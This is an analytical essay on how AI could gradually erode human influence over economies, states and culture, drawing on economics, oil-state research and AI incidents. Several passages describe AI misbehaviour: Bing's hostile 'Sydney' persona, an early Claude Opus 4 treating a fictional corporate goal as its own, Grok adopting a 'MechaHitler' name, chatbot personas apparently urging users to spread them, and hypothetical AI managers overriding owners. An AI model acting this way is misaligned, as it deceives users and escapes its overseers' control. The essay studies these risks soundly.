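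How far this goes probably depends on what people notice. A family will notice a washing machine that floods the kitchen, but is much less likely to notice an insurance policy that costs 5% too much, particularly if an AI agent renews it every year. Delegation is therefore riskiest for the dull purchases people most want to hand over, and safest where they can easily judge the result.

### Could people live off the machines?

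In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household does all the work and owns all the machines. When wages collapse, its income from the machines keeps growing, so the household doesn't become poor. It can still decide what the economy makes.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point against Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson, who co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They wouldn't need to be good investors, because AI could manage their money. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because developers could make new copies so cheaply. Davidson also doesn't see why competition would lead to AI systems owning things, since an owner who lets an AI pursue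 profits without supervision can compete as well as an AI that keeps the profits.

This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but it offers little to people who own nothing. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital and that economic power would become much more concentrated. That concentration might be permanent. In Scott Alexander's summary of the argument, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, so every fortune grows at the same rate and nobody can catch up by working or founding a company. A clerk who started with no savings would still have none unless taxes or public funds provided a share. Without such measures, private ownership would protect the town's landlords but not most of its residents.

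Even capital owners may be less safe than they look. Beren Millidge's *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed huge investments, so they seemed well placed to profit. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were at best a minor force, and in many countries they declined peacefully. Millidge thinks they were tied to the wrong kind of capital. Land gave steady returns, but the fastest growth was in new firms, which often began with a small loan and expanded by reinvesting their own profits. Aristocrats couldn't buy a share of every new firm, just as index funds today don't include every start-up. If the old owners lose even 1% of their share in each round of growth, they have lost half of it after 69 rounds,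 and Millidge believes the real losses are much larger.

Commenters on Millidge's post argued about whether the aristocracy really lost, since many of its heirs are still rich. A bigger problem with the comparison is that aristocrats lost ground to industrialists, who were people with ambitions of their own. One commenter pointed out that owners with well-aligned AI would be more like aristocrats who held a share of the capital and had the same share of industrialists devoted to enriching them. The history shows that one group of owners can displace another, but unless AI systems keep some of what they produce, it doesn't support the idea that humanity as a whole could be displaced.

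Access to the new capital is also unequal. A critic replying under Davidson's post noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers. But such rules shut out AI systems at least as firmly, so by themselves they would enrich well-connected people, as Davidson expects.

Owning a company is also different from running it. Millidge observes that managers know far more about a business than its shareholders, who can usually do little except stop the worst abuses. He expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that work faster than any person can follow. Jan Kulveit, replying to Davidson, cited His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors collected customs for medieval kings, who had a real say over the money. The authority is still named for the king, but he now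 has hardly any say over what it collects. Another commenter objected that English kings gave up their powers only after a beheading and a revolution, so the loss was neither gradual nor peaceful.

Controlling a company may matter less than receiving its dividends, though. A shareholder who has no idea how the company makes money still gives bakers a reason to bake by spending dividends on bread. The greater danger is that the company's AI managers stop paying dividends because they always find a more profitable use for the cash, and no owner can overrule them.

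### An illustration

Suppose AI systems run a sector of the economy that no person effectively directs, and reinvest its profits. The sector starts at 10% of the economy and grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the rest, with both rates compounding continuously. These numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. After t years, the size of the sector relative to everything else is

(10 / 90) × e^(0.2t)

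The two parts are equal in size after about 11 years, and after 20 years the part that people direct has fallen to about 14% of the economy. Yet if that part had grown by 3% a year, it would be 82% larger than at the start, and people could have grown more prosperous throughout. The difference in growth rates matters more than the starting size. With the same difference in growth rates, a sector that began at 1% of the economy would catch up after 23 years, whereas one that began at 10% but grew only 5 percentage points faster than the rest would need 44.

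Such a sector could exist only under demanding conditions. Something other than a human owner would have to decide what happens to the profits. Davidson suggests this could come about if the law let AI systems earn and own property, or if AI systems acting for human owners made more and more decisions that don't reflect the owners' interests. The sector would also need customers, which could include other automated firms, as in Critch and Russell's production web. And it would need land, energy and chips, whose owners would try to charge as much as the sector could pay. Millidge doubts that these owners could take all the gains, because outsiders can't tell how much a new kind of business can pay.

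The growth gap would have to last for a decade or more while people with a lot of money at stake did nothing about it. That is hard to believe if owners still receive reports and can replace the management. Millidge also sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that pursue their own long-term goals, and expects such agents to come from mistakes, hostile people, or firms granting a little more autonomy each year. The last is closest to gradual disempowerment, and it would happen only if owners had stopped checking.

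Owners who do check still need someone to enforce their rights. A clerk who loses her savings can keep earning, but a person who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if a government cancels the shares or stops protecting them.

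## Would states still answer to their citizens?

People who live on dividends or government payments need a state that keeps protecting them once it no longer needs their work.

Today's states need their citizens in at least three ways. They need them to pay taxes. In the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which people pay largely out of wages. States also need soldiers and police to carry out rulers' orders, and officials to apply the law, for example by deciding who qualifies for housing benefit.

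AI could make governments depend less on their citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for staff to carry out policy. If wages shrank, the government would have to tax the companies that own the machines, and would need to satisfy a few hundred large taxpayers instead of millions of small ones. Drones and surveillance software could let a small force control a large population. A single AI system could decide every benefit claim in the country exactly as the minister wanted. These changes needn't happen together, though. A government will probably automate benefit decisions long before it automates its infantry, so citizens who lose one source of influence may keep the others for some time.

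### Why rulers made concessions

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European states came to serve their people because rulers needed men and money for centuries of war with one another. Their subjects resisted, so the rulers bargained, and over time they conceded parliaments, courts and eventually pensions in exchange for taxes and recruits. Tilly thought that many newer states had skipped this bargaining. They got weapons and money from foreign patrons, so their armies grew strong without their rulers having to concede much to anyone at home.

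The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that governments collect taxes poorly by force alone, because they can't audit everyone. Most people pay because they expect the government to keep its promises and their neighbours to pay too, though they also know they could be punished for not paying. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance. It gives citizens some power, because a government that breaks its promises collects less. AI could reduce that power even if people kept their jobs. Software that checked every bank transaction would make evasion difficult whether or not people thought the tax was fair.

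In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites let poorer men vote because they feared revolt, even though they knew those men would want to tax the rich. Elites could promise to share their wealth, but the poor had reason to expect them to break the promise once the danger passed. Giving the poor the vote was more credible because it changed who would make later decisions.

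A simplified version of their model shows what AI might change. Let θ be the share of income that goes to the rich, μ the share of the economy that a revolution would destroy, and p the chance that the revolution succeeds, which the basic model takes as certain. If failed rebels end up with nothing, the poor gain from revolting when

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

Suppose the rich receive 60% of income and a revolution would destroy 30% of the economy. If success is certain, the poor gain by revolting, because they would exchange 40% of today's income for 70%. If police drones cut the chance of success to a half, and the poor get nothing if they fail, they can expect only 35% and are better off not revolting. But automation may also make the rich richer. If the poor's share fell to 5%, even a one-in-ten chance of success would be worth taking. Automation could therefore give people more reason to revolt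 while making revolt less likely to work. If the elite's machines could stop almost any revolt, it would not need to offer the poor money or votes to prevent one.

These are theories of how people won influence. They don't establish that people would lose it if the original reasons disappeared, because institutions can outlive the conditions that created them. Oil provides a partial test of whether that influence would last.

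### What oil did to governments

A rentier state gets its income mainly from natural resources rather than from taxing its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether such income makes states less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each state's score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale with its oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the state already was.

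He estimated that a state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil. The effect was largest in poor countries. A country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head would lose 0.93 points if a new oil field produced $10 billion a year. With an income of $8,000 a head, it would lose only 0.16.

Ross found some support for three explanations: oil lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for repression, and it makes countries richer without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to go with democracy. Taxes mattered less than the slogan "no taxation without representation" suggests. Accounting for them reduced oil's estimated effect by only 17%, and the effect of taxes on democracy faded within two or three years. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on Kulveit and colleagues' paper,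 similarly objects that the link between taxation and representation isn't crucial. Ross also counted taxes on company profits among the taxes that go with democracy, so his result doesn't show how a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would behave.

A correlation across countries can come from something else in their past. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it had oil to sell. Ross noted that oil's effect lost statistical significance when he compared each country only with itself over time. To address this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own histories, using records going back as far as 1800. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

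Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that two centuries of data had hidden a change in the 1970s. Until then, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments nationalised the industry and began taking the money. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from money that reaches the government directly. A country whose AI belonged to foreign companies it couldn't tax would have other problems, but it wouldn't have a rentier state's income.

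Countries seem to become more democratic when they lose oil revenue. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by roughly 10% of GDP over the first decade, and pro-democracy protests increased. These countries were still much less democratic than those without oil.

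Researchers still disagree about how general the pattern is. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think it is overwhelmingly a feature of the monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Indonesia and Mexico were oil-rich dictatorships that became democracies. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found evidence of a curse if they ignored the institutions that had supported democracy beforehand. Ross's review of the field, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies that found a negative effect overall. Ross concluded that oil helps dictatorships last, but that the evidence on whether it weakens existing democracies is mixed. Guyana recently found an enormous amount of oil, but *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that the discovery has not fundamentally transformed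 the country's politics.

So the oil evidence gives good reason to expect that AI revenue would help dictators stay in power, but much weaker reason to expect that it would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship.

### Norway and the pensioners

Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its state investment fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each resident. The country is still one of the world's most democratic. It had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found the oil, and the state still depends on its people: most Norwegians of working age have jobs and pay taxes, and citizens staff the army and the ministries. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but staying democratic would be harder for a state that no longer needed its people.

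Pensioners are a closer comparison. Most of them don't work, and they cost the state a great deal, yet politicians court them because they vote. Britain's "triple lock" policy raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. British children, the country's future workers, are about twice as likely as pensioners to live in poverty, by the government's measure of income after housing costs. If benefits simply followed usefulness, pensioners would be the poorer group.

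This is good evidence that the vote can protect people who produce nothing for the market. But pensioners have allies in workers, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the state still needs those workers. No country has yet had an electorate in which hardly anybody works.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make the most forceful case that such an electorate would lose its influence. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money as taxpayers, workers and customers, and because they can use votes or revolt to threaten whoever holds power.

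At present these reasons support each other. A government that builds a school gets more productive workers, who pay more tax and have more money and education to back their demands. Once AI does the work, the school costs as much as before but brings in nothing, while a data centre or a power station brings in a lot. Parents may still want human teachers, but nobody with the money to pay them has a reason to do so. People who can't earn then find it harder to organise or bargain, so they also become less able to threaten the government.

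Drago and Laine expect AI to have a worse effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army. Oil also runs out, which gives a country like Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train people for them. And a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens might fall behind one that didn't. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

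Drago and Laine's argument is weaker for established democracies. They accept Masi and Ricciuti's finding, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, that countries which were already fairly democratic avoided the harm from oil. Politicians can still win elections by funding schools that bring in no revenue, and governments already pay for plenty of other things that bring in none, such as hospices. A reader of the essays objected that Norway and Congo, which Drago and Laine contrast, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. But the reassuring cases all come from countries that still needed workers, soldiers and officials, so the history of oil can't settle what happens when a government needs none of them.

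How well a dictator provides for the people depends largely on what he fears. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea 109 infants per 1,000 were still dying in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of Oman and other Gulf monarchies to the threat of revolt.

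*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. People can live decently under a ruler who doesn't need their taxes. But if automated police removed the threat of revolt, a future sultan would have less reason to be generous.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that citizens could lose influence once their labour has no value. But he finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and AI companies could lose influence unless the AI systems were misaligned.

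### Soldiers and clerks who refuse

A ruler who depends on people risks disobedience. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. But refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Refusal protects people only if enough others refuse too, and replacing soldiers with machines leaves fewer people who might.

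*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, raises the possibility that robot soldiers will follow orders that people would balk at, and that governments will find mass protest easy to ignore. Individual hackers and saboteurs might still be able to disrupt large systems, but their power over the state would be a poor substitute for that of a majority.

Officials use their discretion more quietly. A clerk who sees that a rule has produced an absurd result can ask a question, delay the letter or tell a journalist. Clerks can also take bribes or punish people they dislike, so replacing them with software that treats everyone alike could make government fairer. But automation went badly wrong in Australia's "Robodebt" scheme. From 2015, the government used software to calculate welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, with much less checking by staff.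 This gave wrong answers for people with irregular work, and hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful demands. Some officials doubted early on that the method was legal. Their discretion produced warnings but was too weak to stop the scheme.

Developers can train AI systems to refuse as well. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed. But copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, whereas soldiers each decide separately. Whoever trains the model can also change what it refuses. Much of the power to refuse would therefore pass from the soldiers to the developer, or to whoever controls the developer.

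### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government and Anthropic have already fought over this power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, insisting on using it for any lawful purpose. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security.

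Courts have reached conflicting decisions. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

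The government has a reasonable argument that Anthropic, unlike the government, is not elected, and would hold an alarming amount of power if it could restrain the army's software in wartime. But allowing "any lawful purpose" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and soldiers' refusal to follow orders has mattered most where the law had failed or the government had stopped obeying it. If armies choose only suppliers who give up all influence over their models, automated forces could end up with neither a soldier's conscience nor a developer's limits. But if developers keep that influence, citizens have to rely on a company's judgement.

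### AI in lawmaking and administration

AI is already doing some of the work of legislators and officials. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to write new laws and amend existing ones, which its government expected to make lawmaking 70% faster. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation was using Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and that staff had been told in a presentation that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption.

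Politicians also use AI to help with their own speeches and decisions. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion. The next month, the British MP Tom Tugendhat accused other MPs of having ChatGPT write their speeches, citing the sudden popularity of the phrase "I rise to speak".

Decisions about individuals affect citizens more directly. Since January 2026, private companies have used AI to help Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, screen requests for certain treatments in six states. Only a human clinician can refuse a request, but the clinician works for a company that earns a share of the money the screening saves.

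The drafting tools could weaken officials' discretion in a less visible way. A government lawyer who spends months writing a safety rule has time to find out whom it will hurt, and perhaps to object. If a tool writes the rule and the lawyer approves it in an afternoon, the lawyer may never learn enough to see a reason to object.

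## Would culture still be shaped by people?

Votes and money protect people only as far as people know what they want and whom to believe. People learn much of this from one another, through parents, neighbours, books, songs and the news. If most of it came from AI instead, people could keep their votes and money but lose influence over the beliefs that guide how they use them.

Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs, practices and values as culture, along with art and media. Their argument draws on the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, who have studied cultural evolution since the 1980s.

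### Ideas that need people

Suppose a baker leaves her dough overnight, the bread keeps longer, and her neighbours copy her. Another baker adds a bitter herb, and nobody copies him. After a few generations the village bakes good bread, though nobody planned the recipe. Like biological evolution, this process requires variation (bakers do things differently), transmission (they learn from one another) and selection (they copy some methods more than others).

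Bad ideas can spread in the same way if they flatter people, frighten them or get them hooked. But until now every idea has depended on people to remember it and pass it on, so an idea that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had a few thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today.

This limit was always loose, because dependence on people rules out only those ideas that destroy their followers faster than they attract new ones. The Shakers were celibate but lasted more than two centuries by recruiting outsiders and adopting orphans. Tobacco use has been even more successful, because it mostly kills people after they have raised children and passed on the habit.

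Even so, Tom Davidson, who disputes much of the argument, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that losing this limit would be dangerous. A country whose people stopped working or having children would once have fallen behind its neighbours, but it might not if machines ran its farms and army.

### What AI changes

*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how AI already affects the variation, transmission and selection of culture. Its best evidence on variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human player had a 1-in-10,000 chance of making. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after the match. Players learned from AlphaGo's moves and also began to invent moves unlike AlphaGo's or those of earlier players.

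Chatbots transmit culture when they teach or edit. They can help revive a dying language, but they can also make a language more uniform if it appears only rarely in their training data. Recommendation systems select some of the culture that people see. On X, formerly Twitter, the "who to follow" feature mostly benefited accounts that were already popular.

People still take part in all of this because recommendation systems respond to their clicks and developers train chatbots on their ratings. The limit on ruinous ideas would weaken further if one AI system wrote an article, another chose it as a source, and a third learned from the result.

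*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, argues that large AI models are a cultural technology rather than participants in culture, and that they are more like markets, bureaucracies or the printing press than like intelligent agents. This is a useful warning against imagining that chatbots have a cultural programme. But it isn't very reassuring, because markets and bureaucracies are the kind of institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to drift without any intention behind it.

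### What spreads, and how fast

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish changes in what culture selects for from changes in how fast selection happens. For example, an article promoting a dangerous diet now spreads if people like it and share it. If most people got their health advice from AI summaries, the article might spread because it was easy for AI systems to read and repeat, even if no person preferred it.

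Faster cultural change could cause harm even if people's tastes still determined what spread. An AI system could write ten thousand versions of an article promoting a harmful diet, test them on readers and keep the ones they shared most, all before the first dieters fell ill. People have grown warier of spam and social media algorithms, but that took years, and a faster culture could produce new dangers before they had adjusted to the old ones.

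Slowing AI down would give people more time to learn which diets make them ill. It would not help much if AI systems were choosing the articles, because they would keep choosing by the same standard. People would then have to choose more of the articles themselves, or find a way to make the AI choose as they would.

### From Sydney to the training data

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the change in selection with "Sydney", a persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It spread in several steps:

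1. In some conversations, the chatbot called itself Sydney and became emotional, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.
2. Users posted their conversations online, and journalists wrote about them.
3. These posts and articles became part of the text from which developers train new models.
4. Later models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.
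5. Companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to stop this from happening.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that Sydney spread because AI systems can represent and reproduce it easily. But people did much of the selecting by sharing conversations that fascinated them. It is also unclear whether the news coverage caused Llama's behaviour, since a model could have learned how to play an unstable computer from decades of science fiction.

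Anthropic documented a clearer case in its 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. In an earlier experiment, researchers had told a Claude model, as fiction, that it was being trained to serve a chicken company, Jones Foods, and to play down concerns about animal welfare. They published about 150,000 transcripts, which ended up in the training data for Claude Opus 4 without the instructions that set up the fiction. An early version of Opus 4 then sometimes treated the story as true. When a tester asked how it was and supplied the reasoning format from the experiment, its reasoning included a reminder to put Jones Foods first.

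Anthropic trained most of this behaviour away and thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model more broadly. The case shows that text about one AI system can change how a later one behaves. It doesn't show that such text outcompetes human culture, because the transcripts affected the model through their number and unusual format. Anthropic could also recognise the problem by the name of a made-up company, but there would be no such clue to a slight shift in attitude caused by millions of ordinary AI-written pages.

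What an AI model writes can now spread online and influence its later answers without any further training. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted xAI's explanation of a fault in its Grok 4 model. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler", and picked up the name. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

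People can also carry personas from one AI system to another. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described chatbot personas whose users posted short prompts, called "seeds", to bring out the same persona elsewhere. These users often saw the relationship as a romance. Nearly all of the personas began in ChatGPT, and the idea of moving to other models often seemed to come from the chatbot. *Persona Parasitology* explores what the comparison with parasites would predict. If the comparison holds, personas that depend on users to post for them should benefit from keeping those users well enough to post, while personas that spread through training data would face no such pressure.

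### Would people choose culture that serves them?

Davidson doubts that people who still have money would lose control of culture. AI might produce nearly everything they read and watch, but they would decide what to pay for. Some would fall for content that exploited their weaknesses, as some already do on TikTok. Davidson expects them to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who chose well. Davidson also argues that people's strong instinct to stay alive would make it hard to win them over to an ideology that favoured human extinction.

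Jan Kulveit replied that culture largely creates people's preferences, which economists tend to take as given. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore shapes what customers demand. He gave the example of anonymous X accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money. In his view, these accounts influence right-wing debate in the United States and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer.

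Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that made the culture, so they would still control what shaped their preferences. Another commenter pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money. The owners of a company that makes addictive videos want a return on their shares and may never watch the videos.

Davidson's argument works best for harms that show quickly. Smokers looked glamorous for decades before most people knew how harmful cigarettes were. Culture also affects who has status, so if people came to admire those who let AI run their lives, copying them would make matters worse.

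But it is hard for culture to change basic motives such as hunger, pain and love for one's children. How much people care about voting, privacy or managing their own affairs varies far more between societies, and those are the preferences that keep people in charge of institutions. AI-made culture could therefore weaken human influence even if it left the basic motives unchanged. Davidson accepts that ordinary competition could make people more willing to hand decisions to AI even if they stayed rich.

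### Could a small share of the money be enough?

One commenter on Davidson's post defended consumer choice with the example of Voltaire. French aristocrats read him even though he attacked their privileges, because nobody on their side was as witty. AI could make it easy for either side to produce witty writing. Suppose groups that favour human control pay for 1% of the AI systems that produce content, and groups that favour AI control pay for the other 99%. If even 1% is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, the two sides compete on equal terms, and people can choose the message they prefer.

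This assumes that extra money soon stops making content more engaging, which is plausible for a joke but less so for a companion that adapts to each user for years. It also assumes that the smaller side can get equally good AI and that people would prefer that side's message, but Kulveit expects the other 99% to change those preferences.

How posts reach readers may matter more than any of this. Someone who sees 200 equally engaging posts a day, picked at random from everything produced, would see about two from the smaller side. That disadvantage would disappear if readers could ask for the smaller side's posts, or if feeds gave each side equal space. So the commenter's argument depends heavily on who controls how posts are ranked.

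### How much AI writes, and who reads it

Estimates of how much online text AI writes range from a tenth to a half, partly because researchers count different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cover old and new pages together. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new websites. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports a count of new articles by the marketing firm Graphite.

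| Source | Sample | Share AI wrote or helped to write |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 | 10%, or over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | About 24% in August 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, August 2022 to May 2025 | About 35% by mid-2025 |
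| Graphite, via Axios | 55,400 English-language articles, January 2020 to March 2026 | About half of new articles since early 2025 (mainly AI-written) |

Visokay and colleagues corrected for detection software's mistakes, while Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that one detector flagged. This may explain some of the gap between their estimates. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles has levelled off, but its share of the whole web can keep rising as new pages are added to old ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

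These figures mostly show wider use of AI. A dog-walking service that has a chatbot write its homepage still decides what to offer. AI text was also most common on the sites that probably have the fewest readers. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals, and on 11.6% of pages on the best connected sites. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* also reported that most AI-generated articles don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers.

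Some evidence suggests that AI makes the web more uniform. Dolezal and colleagues used software to compare the meaning of web pages and found that those with AI text were 33% more alike than those without it, and much more cheerful in tone. But they found no significant loss of factual accuracy or variety of style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed thought that distinctive writing styles were disappearing. The greater similarity may be partly because people use AI for kinds of writing that are already much alike, such as sales pages.

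Vocabulary has changed too. Bestvater and colleagues found that words AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "interplay", had more than doubled in frequency on webpages since 2023. AI wrote some of those pages, so the increase doesn't show that people write or speak differently when they aren't using AI.

### When people learn from AI

A better test of influence is whether people keep an idea after the AI that supplied it is gone. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran such a test with 1,155 people. Players chose ten moves through a network of points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much bigger rewards, which people rarely think to do. Each later group of players could see some of the previous group's scores, pick one player and learn by watching.

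Fifteen of the 30 groups started with three AI players among the eight. In 9 of those 15, people were still using the AI's strategy four generations later. In the all-human groups, only one of 600 people discovered it. By the end, every player in the mixed groups had learned through a chain of teachers that began with an AI system.

By that measure, the human players lost nearly all their influence to the machines. But it was people who chose, usually the player with the highest score, and they earned more as a result. Ideologies and ways of life have no such score. Ideas from AI also don't always last. In a 2022 experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people copied a better solution from an AI system, but later learners didn't adopt it.

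### Attachment to chatbots

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 24% do so daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. These figures don't show how many people treat a chatbot as a companion, but a dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-4o gives some idea of how attached people can become. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, users protested under the slogan "#keep4o", and the company temporarily restored the model for paying customers, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts.

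*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of a personal bond with the model in 402 (27%). Other posts came from people who had built their work around the model. In a larger collection, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 6,262 posts (about 11%) as being about collective action. People who join a protest are likely to be unusually attached, so these figures don't measure how common such bonds are among all users.

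Customers demanded GPT-4o and for a while got it, much as Davidson would predict. But using the model had helped create that demand, which is Kulveit's point. OpenAI still ended developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026.

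## Which institutions are most exposed, and can losses spread between them?

Economies, states and cultures could all come to need people less, though probably at different rates, and some would be better protected than others. Three questions help to rank how exposed each one is. Does the institution serve people mainly because it needs them? How much would it gain by automating, or lose by refusing to? If it stopped needing people, would anything else make it serve them?

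### A rough ranking

Kulveit and colleagues don't rank institutions, and they mention research and education only briefly. The order below, from most to least exposed, is a judgement, and some of the rankings are close.

| Institution | Does it serve people because it needs them? | Pressure to automate | What check would remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economies** | Mostly, since most people can buy things only because they work | Strong, because rivals can undercut a firm that refuses | Taxes, regulation and owners who spend their dividends |
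| **Autocratic states** | Mostly, since rulers need soldiers, officials and workers | Strong in armies and policing | Very little |
| **Cultures** | Largely, since ideas have needed people to pass them on | Strong in making content, weaker in choosing it | People's own tastes, which culture also shapes |
| **Research and education** | Partly, since employers and states want skilled people | Strong in research, moderate in schools | Funders, parents and voters |
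| **Democratic states** | Partly, since elections also matter | Strong in armies, moderate in offices | Elections and courts |
| **Courts** | Only a little, since the law obliges judges to hear people | Weak, since courts have few rivals | Appeals and legislatures, if the government obeys |

Economies are the most exposed because a firm that refuses to automate can lose its customers within months. A ruler who refuses may stay in power for decades, and automating an army takes robots as well as software. But almost nothing would restrain an autocracy that did automate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that South Korea and Taiwan, while still autocracies, had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn them into democracies after two generations. An autocracy that automated before making those investments might never need to make them.

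Courts are the least exposed because a judge hears a claimant whether or not the state needs the claimant's work. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could make the law too complicated for people to deal with unaided. Courts also have no soldiers of their own, so a ruling against the government matters only if the government obeys it.

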